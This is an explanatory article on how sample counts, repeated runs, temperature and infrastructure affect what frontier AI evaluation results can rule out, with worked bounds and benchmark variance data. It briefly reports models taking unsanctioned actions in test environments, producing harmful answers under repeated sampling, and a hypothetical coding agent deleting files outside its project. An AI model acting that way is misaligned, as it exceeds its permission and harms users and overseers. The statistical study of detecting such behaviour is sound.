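# How many samples and runs published evaluations of frontier AI models use, and what those numbers can rule out

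## Prompts, samples and runs: what a result of zero can exclude

An evaluation of an AI model is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for grading the responses. Most evaluations today test large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and produce new text in reply to a user. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI evaluate each new model for skill and harmful behaviour before release. They publish many of the results in a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Third-party evaluators such as METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research run further tests.

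Evaluators try some items once, others ten times and a few several hundred times, whereas a popular product answers millions of queries. The difference matters most when a test finds no misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in 0 of 200 attempts, its true rate of misbehaviour may be zero, but it may also be 1%, since a model with that rate would pass the same test 13% of the time. Elementary statistics gives an upper limit on the true rate, but how far one can trust that limit depends on how the evaluators spread the 200 attempts over different prompts.

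### The terms, with a small example

Suppose a bank plans to use a language model in its customer chat and wants to know whether the model would ever disclose one customer's balance to another. A tester writes 50 messages in which someone uses a pretext to ask about another person's account. Each message is a *prompt*, or item. In other evaluations, an item may be an exam question, a scenario or a programming task. The tester sends every message to the model four times, and each reply is a *sample*. For an agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser, a sample is one complete attempt at the task. A *run* is one pass through all 50 messages, so this evaluation has four runs. The *sample budget* is the number of items multiplied by the number of samples per item, here 50 × 4 = 200.

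The bank cares about the *per-query rate*, the share of queries in a stated population that lead to a disclosure. This rate is the average of the queries' *elicitation probabilities*. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces the behaviour when the model answers it once. Suppose this probability is 10% for two of the 50 messages and zero for the other 48. The per-query rate over the 50 messages is then 0.4%. Only eight of the tester's 200 samples come from the two vulnerable messages, so the evaluation has a 0.9^8, or 43%, chance of reporting 0 of 200 even though the model has a real defect.

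### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1 the software uses the model's probabilities as they are, and lower temperatures shift weight towards the most likely tokens.

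Differences between attempts can grow in an agent, because the software carries out the generated text as instructions. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent that receives the same complaint several times. One attempt may start with a clarifying question, another may check the account, and another may pass the case to a human. The agent then gets different information in each attempt, so the attempts diverge further. Databases, web pages and time-outs also change between attempts, and no model setting can prevent that.

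Outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He requested 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a large open model at temperature zero and got 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". He traced the variation to the number of requests a server handles together, which changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers and therefore the rounding. Rounding errors this small can only swap tokens with nearly tied scores, so the 8 in 1,000 reflects the server's load and is a poor guide to the probability the model gives each phrase. Similarly, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that, across several types of chip, numerical noise barely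 changed token probabilities near 0 or 1 and mainly affected those between 0.2 and 0.8.

Many published tests use a temperature of zero, or *greedy decoding*, to make results reproducible. Suppose that, after one of the bank's messages, the model gives 97% probability to a token that opens a refusal and 3% to a token that opens a disclosure. Greedy decoding picks the refusal every time, so a thousand repetitions give no more information than one. A customer whose reply is sampled at a temperature of 1 would receive the disclosure 3% of the time. Temperatures between 0 and 1 also distort the rate. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, so the 3% token would come up about once in a thousand draws.

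A single unlikely token can make the rest of an answer much more likely. *Leak@k* (2025) gives an example from research on unlearning, the attempt to remove particular information from a trained model. Once a random draw had picked the first token of the sensitive answer, the model gave much higher probability to the tokens that complete it. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) tested a version of Meta's Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to lose its knowledge of Harry Potter. The knowledge seemed to be gone under greedy decoding, but the model still produced correct answers with random draws. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the probability of a leak was above 10%, though the typical leak rate may well have been lower than these bounds.

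The largest gap comes from taking far more samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests under greedy decoding. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. The ranking of models also changed. One Llama model failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first but lost that advantage after 1,000 samples per request. The experiment produced about three million responses per model, far too many for people to read, so an automatic grader judged them. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, that alone would mark 63% of the requests as having produced a harmful answer. Grading errors seem unlikely to explain the whole rise, but they could explain part of it.

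Greedy decoding catches a failure only when it is the model's most likely answer, so it misses a failure that is always the second most likely. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) used 100 samples for each prompt and temperature, and reports that about 5.5% of responses at temperature zero were failures.

Random sampling does not solve the problem if the number of samples is small, and post-training makes the shortfall easy to overlook. In post-training, developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Models tend to give more uniform answers afterwards. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 13 models from the open Olmo 3 family on 15 tasks and located the loss of variety in the trained weights rather than in the format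 of written-out reasoning that some of the models use. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), larger instruction-trained models mostly wrote less varied stories than smaller ones.

Neither study measured rare harmful answers, so the link to safety testing is indirect. But an answer with a probability of 1% is absent from ten samples about 90% of the time, however similar the other answers are. A tester who reads ten nearly identical refusals could therefore wrongly conclude that the model always refuses.

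### The bound after zero events

Let p be the per-query rate and suppose that the n samples are independent, each a fresh draw from the same population of queries. A single sample shows no event with probability 1 − p, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The *95% upper bound* is the rate at which a clean result would turn up only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

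A result of zero would have a probability below 5% at any higher rate, and in this sense the test excludes those rates. Taking logarithms gives the approximation that most people use. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and it works well once n exceeds about 30.

| Samples, all clean (n) | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 behaviour at least once |
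|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 63% |

Ten clean samples are thus compatible with a behaviour that occurs on one query in four. To exclude a rate ten times smaller, a tester needs ten times as many samples.

The 95% confidence level is a convention. For any error level α, the upper bound is 1 − α^(1/n), and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends this formula to medical researchers who want to set their own level. At 99% confidence, the rule of three's 3/n becomes roughly 4.6/n, so 200 clean samples exclude only rates above 2.3%. The leakage bound that Scholten and colleagues use reduces to 1 − α^(1/n) when no leak occurs.

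Evaluation reports also use other methods, which give different figures for the same data. The usual error bar, based on the central limit theorem, is proportional to √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate, so it is zero when there are no events. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that this wrongly suggests certainty, and recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian calculation with a Beta distribution. After 100 clean samples, the Wilson interval ends at 3.7% rather than 3.0%, mostly because it is two-sided and reserves only 2.5% of error for each end. A one-sided Bayesian bound with a uniform prior gives 2.9%. The differences between these bounds are small compared with the gap between any of them and an error bar of zero.

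The 3/n bound assumes that the evaluators would have noticed any failure that occurred. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who read "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thorough the detection was, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. In AI testing, detection depends on the grader. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) compared an automatic grader with human labels on 200 responses and found that it caught 76% of the failures. With such a grader, the bound rises from 3/n to about 3.9/n, because a result of zero limits only the rate of failures that the grader catches. For 200 samples, the bound rises from 1.5% to 2.0%.

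A behaviour with per-query rate p appears at least once in n independent samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 queries, 200 samples have a 2% chance of including it. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 samples, which is the rule of three solved for the number of samples (n ≈ 3/p).

Tests of skill use the same arithmetic under other names. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. A model that solves a task 30% of the time has a pass@5 of 83% and a pass^5 of 0.2%. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) states that with n samples on a problem, any pass rate below 1/n will probably look like zero. This is too pessimistic for rates near 1/n, where the chance of at least one success is about 63%, but at a third of that rate the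 chance falls to 28%. The researchers took at least 16,384 samples per problem for each model to measure very small pass rates.

*Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of which features of a situation lead a model to act without permission, lists sample counts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 11 test environments. Opus took no unsanctioned actions in nine of them, with between 182 and 503 samples in each. If the samples were independent, the 95% upper bounds on the true rate range from 1.6% down to 0.6%. In one of these environments, Opus had 0 unsanctioned actions in 208 samples, while Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 4.5 had 123 in 9,844, a rate of 1.25%. A model with exactly Sonnet's rate would have no unsanctioned actions in 208 samples about 7% of the time. The zero therefore suggests that Opus behaves better there, but does not on its own establish this at the 95% level.

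Some advice on sample sizes is meant for finding out what a model usually does, and can mislead when used to rule out rare behavior. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of 20 responses on 92.5% of prompts, and three samples were enough to reach 95% agreement. Three samples may be adequate for identifying the usual behavior, but a majority label counts a prompt as safe even if one reply in 20 is harmful. A prompt with 20 clean replies may still have an elicitation probability of up to 14%.

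### Several samples on one prompt

The derivation above assumes that samples are independent, but repeated samples on the same prompt usually are not. If a prompt reliably leads the model to a disclosure, or never does, a second sample on it adds almost no information.

Survey researchers and trial designers face this problem whenever they study pupils from the same class or patients from the same practice. They describe the resemblance with an intraclass correlation r, the share of the total variation that lies between groups and not within them. With m members per group, the variance of an average grows by the factor 1 + (m − 1)r, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* presents under its usual name, the design effect. Applied to an evaluation, m samples on one prompt are worth

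m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent samples, and the sum over all prompts is the *effective sample size*. If r is 0, ten samples count as ten. If r is 1, they count as one, which is the case that *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes for patients: when the members of a group are identical, there is no advantage in measuring more than one. At r = 0.5, ten samples are worth 1.8.

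The prompts may also be related to one another. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which software generates many variants of each template. The standard deviation of the score between draws was 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. The correlation between variants of a template was about 0.74, so by the formula 100 problems from ten templates carry the information of roughly 13. The measured loss was somewhat larger, because a draw of 100 templates uses up much of the available pool, and scores from such draws therefore vary less than the formula assumes.

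On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation within a project was only about 0.03. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports that on popular evaluations, error bars that allow for such grouping can be more than three times as wide as those that ignore it. In the bank's evaluation, 50 messages that reword five pretexts would provide less evidence than 50 messages that each use a different pretext.

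Suppose the bank's tester can draw 1,000 samples, either by writing 1,000 messages and sampling each once or by writing 100 messages and sampling each ten times, and no disclosure occurs either way. If every message has the same small elicitation probability, both designs exclude rates above 0.3%. If instead a few possible messages always cause a disclosure and the rest never do, repeats add no information. The design with 100 messages then amounts to 100 samples and excludes only rates above about 3%, while the design with 1,000 messages still excludes rates above 0.3%.

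Most real behaviours probably lie between these extremes. If a fraction f of messages is vulnerable, and each sample from a vulnerable message elicits the behaviour with probability q, the per-query rate is f × q. A randomly chosen message elicits the behaviour at least once in m samples with probability f × (1 − (1 − q)^m). Setting this equal to the zero-event bound for k messages, 1 − 0.05^(1/k), and solving for f × q gives the following upper limits.

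| Elicitation probability on the vulnerable prompts | Rate excluded by 1,000 prompts, one sample each | Rate excluded by 100 prompts, ten samples each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.30% | 0.31% |
| 10% | 0.30% | 0.45% |
| 50% | 0.30% | 1.5% |
| 100% | 0.30% | 3.0% |

In this set-up r is nearly equal to q when vulnerable messages are rare, so the table provides a check on the formula for effective sample size. At q = 10% the formula gives 526 effective samples and a bound of 0.57%, somewhat higher than the exact bound of 0.45%. The formula describes the spread of an average, so it is only a guide when no events have been observed.

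An evaluator who has seen no events cannot estimate r from the results, because results that are all zero have no variation to divide between prompts and samples. The estimate has to come from other data, such as results from an earlier model that failed on the same prompts. Qiu makes a similar argument about benchmarks with few sources, and shows that results from a separate pilot can supply the missing information. Without such data, it seems prudent to report both the bound that counts prompts and the bound that counts samples.

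Data from Broadwater and Broadwater suggest that failures concentrate on particular prompts. They tested two small open models on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a collection of risky requests, sampling each prompt five times in one run and 150 times in another. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 7.50% of responses were unsafe at five samples and 7.54% at 150. If every prompt had carried that same risk, about 1,840 prompts would have failed at least once in five samples and nearly all of them in 150, but only 771 and 1,554 did. For Gemma 3n E4B, 0.63% of responses were unsafe in both runs. The number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 84 to 290, whereas equal risk across prompts would have produced about 3,500 at 150 samples.

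Taking thirty times as many samples per prompt left the average rate almost unchanged, so a tester who only wants the average is better off using extra samples on new prompts. A tester who wants to know which prompts can fail needs many samples per prompt. Of the 4,923 prompts on which Qwen did not fail in five samples, 790 (16%) failed in the larger run. Five samples without a failure on one prompt cannot rule out an elicitation probability of 45%, and 150 cannot rule out 2%. Repeated sampling also matters for deliberate attacks, since an attacker who finds a promising prompt can send it again.

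### From a rate to a number of events

If a behaviour never occurs in 1,000 samples, the upper bound on its rate is about 0.3%. Over ten million queries to a deployed product, that rate would produce 30,000 events. The true number may be far lower or even zero, but the test can't rule out 30,000. The upper bound on the number of events is about three times the number of queries divided by the number of samples, so lowering it to one event in ten million queries would take 30 million samples with no occurrences. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 queries has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples, yet it would occur about 1,000 times in ten million queries. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that direct evaluation lacks the resolution to estimate severe and rare behaviours that can matter at the volume of a deployed product.

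The multiplication is valid only if the test prompts resemble the queries the product will receive. Evaluators often write prompts far more provocative than ordinary queries. If one query in a thousand resembled the bank's test messages, ten million queries would contain 10,000 of that kind, and a bound of 0.3% would allow at most 30 disclosures among them. The test would put no statistical bound on disclosures in the other 9,990,000.

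## One coding benchmark run many times: how far single-run scores vary

Researchers have studied random variation between runs most thoroughly on tests of skill, where successes and failures are both common and one run already gives a usable score. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), most groups let an agent try each task once and publish the share it solved. To measure how much such a score can vary, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran all of SWE-bench Verified ten times for each of 12 set-ups. Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks gives an agent a problem report from an open-source software project, and automated tests check whether the agent's code change fixes the problem.

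### Ten runs of the same agent

An agent in this study is a model together with a *scaffold*, the program that passes the task to the model, carries out the commands it writes and returns the results. The researchers used three open models: Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training in programming; and Devstral 2, a larger programming model from Mistral. They combined each model with two scaffolds, a minimal one of their own named nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, on which DeepSWE-preview had trained. They ran each pair at the temperature its developers suggest and again at zero. Each of the 12 resulting set-ups attempted 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts and 25.58 billion tokens.

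| Model and scaffold | Mean score at the suggested temperature (standard deviation between runs) | Mean score at temperature zero (standard deviation between runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
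| Devstral 2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral 2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The widest gap was for Devstral 2 on nano-agent at temperature zero, which solved 60.6% of the tasks in one run and 66.6% in another. This gap tends to grow with the number of runs, and for ten runs it is typically about three standard deviations. The standard deviation is therefore more useful, and it ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Ten runs measure it only roughly (the true value could be 30% lower or 80% higher), so small differences between the rows mean little.

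Scores still varied between runs at temperature zero, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points. The abstract's "exceeding 1.5" holds for only half of these set-ups. DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent also solved fewer tasks at temperature zero, 20.4% compared with 31.4% at a temperature of 1. A tester who chose zero for reproducibility would have understated this agent's score by 11 points.

Two attempts at the same task start from identical text but diverge early. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was the 5th at a temperature of 1 and the 56th at zero, both within about the first 1% of the attempt. In one example, Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began two attempts at a task from the web framework Django with the same 93 tokens. One attempt then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file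 and inserted its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. This doesn't show that the 94th token decided the outcome, since everything after it varied too.

The ten runs also allow estimates of pass@k and pass^k. DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5), and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). Pass@5 is more relevant to someone who can check each result and try again, and pass^5 to someone who leaves the agent unattended. If every task had carried the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 0.5%. Success is therefore concentrated on particular tasks, much as harmful answers are on particular prompts, although many tasks are solved only some of the time. Devstral 2 on nano-agent solved 63.5% on a single attempt, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and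 a pass^5 of 49.1%. The largest gain from retrying was 24.9 points between one attempt and five, for Devstral 2 on R2E-Gym at temperature zero. The paper's introduction and conclusion give this number as the largest gap between the best and the worst case, but that gap is 37.4 points, for DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym.

### What this does to a gain of two or three points

Many papers report an improvement of two or three points based on one run each of the old and new systems. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the median in this study, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Two runs of the same agent would then differ by at least two points about 35% of the time, and by at least three points about 16% of the time. A developer who ran the benchmark ten times and published the best run would, on average, overstate the agent's mean score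 by 2.3 points.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs would settle such a claim. For a true gain of Δ points and a standard deviation of σ between runs, each agent needs about

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

runs for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% significance level. With σ = 1.5, that is nine runs per agent for a gain of two points and 36 for a gain of one point, while a gain of ten points shows up in a single run. An attempt in their experiment used about 426,000 tokens on average, so a comparison of two agents with 36 runs each would take some 15 billion tokens.

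These run counts might be too high for the strongest models. The three models solved between 16% and 64% of the tasks. If attempts are independent, the standard deviation of single-run scores cannot exceed √(p(1 − p)/500), where p is the average score. This limit falls from 2.2 points at 50% to 1.3 points at 90%. The counts also apply only to these 500 tasks. Nine runs can establish that one agent beats another on SWE-bench Verified, but a different set of 500 tasks might have favoured the other agent.

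### Miller's formula: error from the questions and error from the answers

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that covers both the choice of tasks and the randomness of the attempts. He imagines that the questions in a benchmark come at random from a much larger pool of possible questions, and that each question has its own probability x of a correct answer. For n questions with K samples on each,

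variance of the mean score = (V_question + V_answer / K) / n.

V_question is the variance of x across the pool, and it is large when some questions are easy and others nearly impossible. V_answer is the average of x(1 − x), the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer to a question with success probability x. Averaging K answers to each question divides V_answer by K but leaves V_question unchanged, because asking a question again does not make it more typical of the pool. Only adding questions reduces what both terms contribute to the variance of the benchmark score.

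For example, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on R2E-Gym, so a single attempt at a randomly chosen task has a variance of 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.226, which is the sum of V_question and V_answer. All ten runs used the same 500 tasks, so the standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs comes from V_answer alone. V_answer is therefore 500 × 0.015² = 0.113, and V_question is the remaining 0.113. The standard error, the square root of the variance of the mean score, depends on how the evaluator allocates the attempts, as follows.

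| Attempts in total | Standard error if all go to the same 500 tasks | Standard error if each goes to a different task |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 2,500 | 1.6 points | 0.9 points |
| 5,000 | 1.6 points | 0.7 points |

Running the same tasks more times cannot bring the error below 1.5 points. The even split between V_question and V_answer is a rough estimate and applies only to this agent. For Devstral 2 on nano-agent, the same calculation gives a V_answer of 0.061 out of a total of 0.232, so unlimited repetition would reduce the error by only 14%. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent, but they come from 12 projects. With an average of 42 tasks per project, even the low within-project correlation of 0.03 that Qiu measured would more than double the variance of a single-run score.

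Miller gives the example of a benchmark whose questions have success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V_question is 1/12 and V_answer is 1/6. Relative to one sample per question, two samples remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and no number can remove more than two thirds. He advises evaluators to raise K, the number of samples per question, until V_answer/K is small compared with V_question.

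The same example shows why he warns against lowering the temperature to steady a score. At temperature zero, every success probability above one half becomes 1 and every one below it becomes 0. V_answer drops to zero, but V_question rises from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is as noisy as before, and further runs no longer reduce the noise.

To compare two models, Miller recommends subtracting their scores question by question, which cancels much of V_question because models tend to find the same questions easy. He calculates that a benchmark needs about 969 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, and suggests at least 1,000 for new benchmarks. The calculation assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the models' success probabilities and no randomness in the answers. Miller uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference, but that correlation gives 1/12, which lowers the requirement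 to about 730 questions. Real answers are random, however. With a V_answer of 1/6 for each model, the requirement is about 3,600 questions at one sample per question and about 1,000 at ten.

An evaluator therefore has to decide whether a score describes these particular questions or the kind of question they represent. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, it separates *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the given questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions. The usual error bar, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by √n, is too wide for benchmark accuracy. It is valid for generalized accuracy, and more trials per question can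 narrow it. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Keller and colleagues also fit a statistical model that estimates a difficulty for each question, and they apply it to 22 language models on three benchmarks. It usually gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions, and it separates variation between questions from variation among repeated answers to the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on each of two groups of questions, one about small tables of data and one about the validity of logical arguments. But on the table questions, a model's answers to the same question were more consistent, and the questions differed more from one another. Repeated sampling would therefore reduce uncertainty less on the table questions.

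### How much does another run buy?

Three studies have measured how much repeated runs help, and their conclusions seem to conflict. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit. The study gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website for programming exercises, and ran each problem five times with each of two prompt styles, at a temperature of 0.3. LeetCode's own judge marked all 15,840 programs. Averaged over the models, 79.7% of the problems had the same result in all five runs, so V_answer was small. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the error bars by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model.

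Zhou and colleagues also show that counting five runs on each of 99 problems as 495 independent results gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about these 99. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable, including the top three models.

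By contrast, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang at Meta, 2025) found that randomness in models' answers usually added more noise to the difference between two models than the choice of questions did. It compared pairs of models on the same questions, using millions of graded answers on public benchmarks. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, the noise from answers was about twice the noise from questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, a model that solves half the problems needs a 12-point lead for statistical significance if the evaluator runs each model once and compares only their average scores. The required lead falls to 8 points if the evaluator either averages many runs or compares the models problem by problem, and to between 2 and 4 points if the evaluator does both.

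Wang found the strongest effect for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point. On SWE-bench Verified, the noise from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the noise from random attempts, so averaging 36 attempts per task would reduce the total error to about a quarter of its size with one attempt. When each task is attempted only once, Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of the difference between two models is about √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified that is 2.2 points for models that solve half of the tasks, so a lead has to exceed 4.4 points to be significant. The leads of two or three points that are usually claimed are not significant by this rule either.

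Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. The 14% and 23% in Zhou and colleagues' study refer to the error in using one model's score to estimate its performance on new problems, and differences in difficulty count fully towards that error. Wang measured the difference between two models on the same questions, so most of the variation in difficulty cancels out. The studies also used different temperatures. In Wang's data for CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, answers contributed more noise than questions at a temperature of 0.8 and less at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Miller's argument about lowering the temperature predicts this pattern. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their limits on how much repetition can help apply only at a temperature of 0.3, and that repetition could help more on a benchmark with more problems of middling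 difficulty.

*Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compares model rankings from single runs with rankings from three runs combined. The researchers gave eight models 105 mathematics problems three times, in Spanish and English and with and without an instruction to reason step by step, at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers between runs on about 35% of the problems, and Grok 4 on about 10%. Of the 12 single-run rankings, 10 ordered at least one pair of models differently from the combined ranking. The researchers report that a second run removed about 83% of these reversals, and they recommend at least two runs.

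The evidence for that recommendation is weaker than the percentages make it look. A reversal between two models with nearly equal scores counts as much as one between models that are far apart, and none of the researchers' conclusions about statistical significance changed between one run and three. The combined ranking also includes the runs being compared with it, so two runs out of three will agree with it partly for that reason. The paper describes the standard error as falling roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs, which would mean a 42% drop from one run to three, but it fell by only 5%. A 5% drop fits Miller's formula better, with most of the error coming from the choice of questions.

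How many runs an evaluator should make thus depends on the purpose. Zhou and colleagues propose a pilot of two or three runs, which is enough to estimate V_question and V_answer, and then a formula for the rest. If a new problem costs c_p to write and check and one sample costs c_g, the most precise use of a fixed budget is

K = √((V_answer × c_p) / (V_question × c_g))

samples per problem. On their benchmark, five samples per problem were the best choice only if a new problem cost about as much as 73 to 88 samples, and one sample was best if it cost less than about 3.5. Someone who wants to know which of two similar models is better on a fixed benchmark is in a different position, and may need the nine runs of Bjarnason and colleagues or the 36 of Wang's example.

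Official guidance from 2026 is more general. *Best Practice* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to choose a number of items and trials that balances statistical power against budget, but suggests no figures. NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results.

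Repeated runs also show which items are unstable. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) criticises the common practice of averaging over runs or reporting pass@k because it hides disagreement on individual items. The software package it introduces, evalstats, reports the variance for each input alongside the means.

### Intervals for small benchmarks

Miller's 95% interval is the average score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which he calculates from his variance formula. This assumes that the average score follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova reject that assumption for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. They also criticise the error bar of zero after a result of zero.

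Suppose a model answers 95% of all possible questions correctly, and a benchmark contains 20 of them. The model has a 36% chance of getting all 20 right, in which case the error bar is zero and the interval misses the true value. Across all possible scores, the supposed 95% interval contains the true value only 64% of the time. The Wilson interval after 20 correct answers runs from 84% to 100%, which includes the true value.

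Wang accepts the objection for small benchmarks but adds that with 100 questions the errors matter only for claims of very high confidence. Scores near 0% or 100% are still a problem at that size because there are few successes or few failures to count. For a score of 35% on 500 tasks, the error from the normal approximation is small and matters much less than the choice of tasks and the randomness of the attempts.

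### Infrastructure noise

Every calculation so far assumes that the test conditions stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, another benchmark for programming agents, in which only the memory and processing power available to the agent varied. The Claude model, scaffold and tasks stayed the same. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task, and under the strictest of six settings, the system stopped any attempt that exceeded it. The score was 6 points higher under the most generous setting, which had no limit.

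Part of the gain came from fewer crashes. Technical failures fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strict setting to 2.1% when agents could use three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% without a limit. Up to three times the recommendation, the score changed no more than noise could explain, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while failures fell by only 1.6 percentage points. The looser limits made the benchmark easier, because with more memory the agent could install large software packages and run demanding tests, and so solve tasks it couldn't solve before.

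Anthropic repeated the experiment on SWE-bench with 227 problems and ten samples on each. The score was 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. If V_answer was near the 0.113 estimated above for DeepSWE-preview, the difference has a standard error of about one point, so this result alone is suggestive. But Anthropic also reports that the score rose steadily with memory, as it had on Terminal-Bench.

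This kind of error is the same in every run on the same machines, so more runs don't remove it. An evaluator could run a benchmark 36 times, get a very narrow interval and still be several points away from a colleague with different hardware. Anthropic's engineers have also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly under heavy traffic, though they have not measured this formally. They recommend running a benchmark at several times of day and on several days, and being sceptical of leads below three points unless the test conditions are documented and matched.

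### What an average score cannot show

These critiques all concern average scores, and an evaluator could follow all their advice without learning anything about rare behaviour. Suppose a programming agent deletes files outside its own project once in 10,000 attempts. Even if every deletion turned a success into a failure, the average score would fall by 0.01 points, 1/150 of a typical standard deviation between runs. The score would probably not change at all, because the automated tests check only whether the repaired code works.

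If such a deletion happened once in 10,000 attempts, the 5,000 attempts that Bjarnason and colleagues collected for each set-up would have a 61% chance of containing none. By the rule of three, finding none would rule out only rates of about 6 in 10,000 or higher.

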